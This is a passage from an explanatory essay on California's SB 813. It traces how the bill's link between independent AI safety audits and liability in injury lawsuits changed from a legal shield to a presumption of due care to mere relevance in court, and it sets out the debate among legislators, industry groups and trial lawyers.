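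| Version | Effect in a lawsuit over injury or property damage |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Certification is a defence to liability, except for intentional misconduct |
| Amendments agreed in April 2025 | The court presumes that the developer of a certified system took due care, unless evidence shows otherwise |
| Law signed in September 2026 | An audit is relevant to the case but does not decide it |

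Supporters of the early model thought legislators could not keep up with AI, while independent experts could keep revising their standards. They expected legal protection to give companies a reason to submit to those standards voluntarily. The law firm Pillsbury wrote that the bill would reduce regulatory uncertainty and encourage responsible innovation. Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* called it a predictable alternative to heavy-handed regulation, but warned legislators against deciding too early who should certify companies.

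A company that pays for a demanding examination and fixes every problem it reveals has done what society wants from it. If a jury can later treat that company like one that never tested anything, fewer companies will pay for such examinations.

Opponents replied that the bill would remove the main reason to stay careful after certification. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gives the example of a company that runs self-driving cars with certified software. The company notices serious safety problems but keeps the cars on the road, and one of them kills a pedestrian. Under the original bill, the pedestrian's family could not have held the company or the developer liable, because neither had intended the death. Companies would also have had a reason not to look for dangers, since knowing about them might make the harm look intentional.

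The committee also expected certifiers to compete for customers by lowering their standards, with the loss of their designation as the only penalty. Fathom, the organisation that sponsored the bill, hoped to become a certifier and believed only a handful of organisations would qualify. The Consumer Attorneys of California, a trial lawyers' association, added that a company that had followed good standards could already use them in its defence in court, and that injured people should not lose their claims because a company had followed poor ones.

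This last argument may be little comfort to careful companies, but it answers most of the case for a shield.

The April 2025 compromise would have changed less than it seems, because an injured person who sues for negligence normally has to prove carelessness anyway. The presumption of due care would add little to that burden if any credible evidence could rebut it, but people without access to the developer's records could lose their cases if judges demanded strong evidence. The successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that the presumption was later dropped from the bill.

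Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final version of SB 813 on 9 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 January, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set the rules for designating "independent verification organizations". These organizations may charge market rates to the companies they assess, but the payment can't depend on the result. No company has to hire one, and designation does not mean that the state endorses any AI system. CIO Dive reports that Newsom also signed a companion law creating a state registry of AI auditors.

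The clause on lawsuits applies to audits that follow a standard identified under the law, so it may have little effect until the agency identifies one. It also mentions only the fact that an audit took place, while an injured person would presumably want to show what the auditors found. A company that fears such use of the findings may prefer not to have an audit.

BSA, a software industry association, welcomed late amendments that removed a planned state commission and state-written safety standards, but still thought a separate Californian framework was premature.

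Other American proposals oblige developers to be checked more than they reward them for it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes the Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill from June 2026 under which a federal centre would license verification organisations. Large developers of the most advanced models would have to hire one of these organisations twice a year, and the centre could refer problems to the attorney general. The committee's summary mentions no protection from lawsuits for developers that pass. Illinois's legislature passed a bill in 2026 that requires yearly independent audits of such developers.

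California's final rule suits certificates better than a shield from liability does, because it lets a court consider what the evaluators examined. Suppose the hospital mounts its cameras at four metres, although the certificate for the lobby version allows no more than three, and a false alert leads to the visitor's broken wrist. The certificate would help the maker, which had stated the limit, and count against the hospital, which ignored it. Under the original bill, the hospital could have used the same certificate as its defence.
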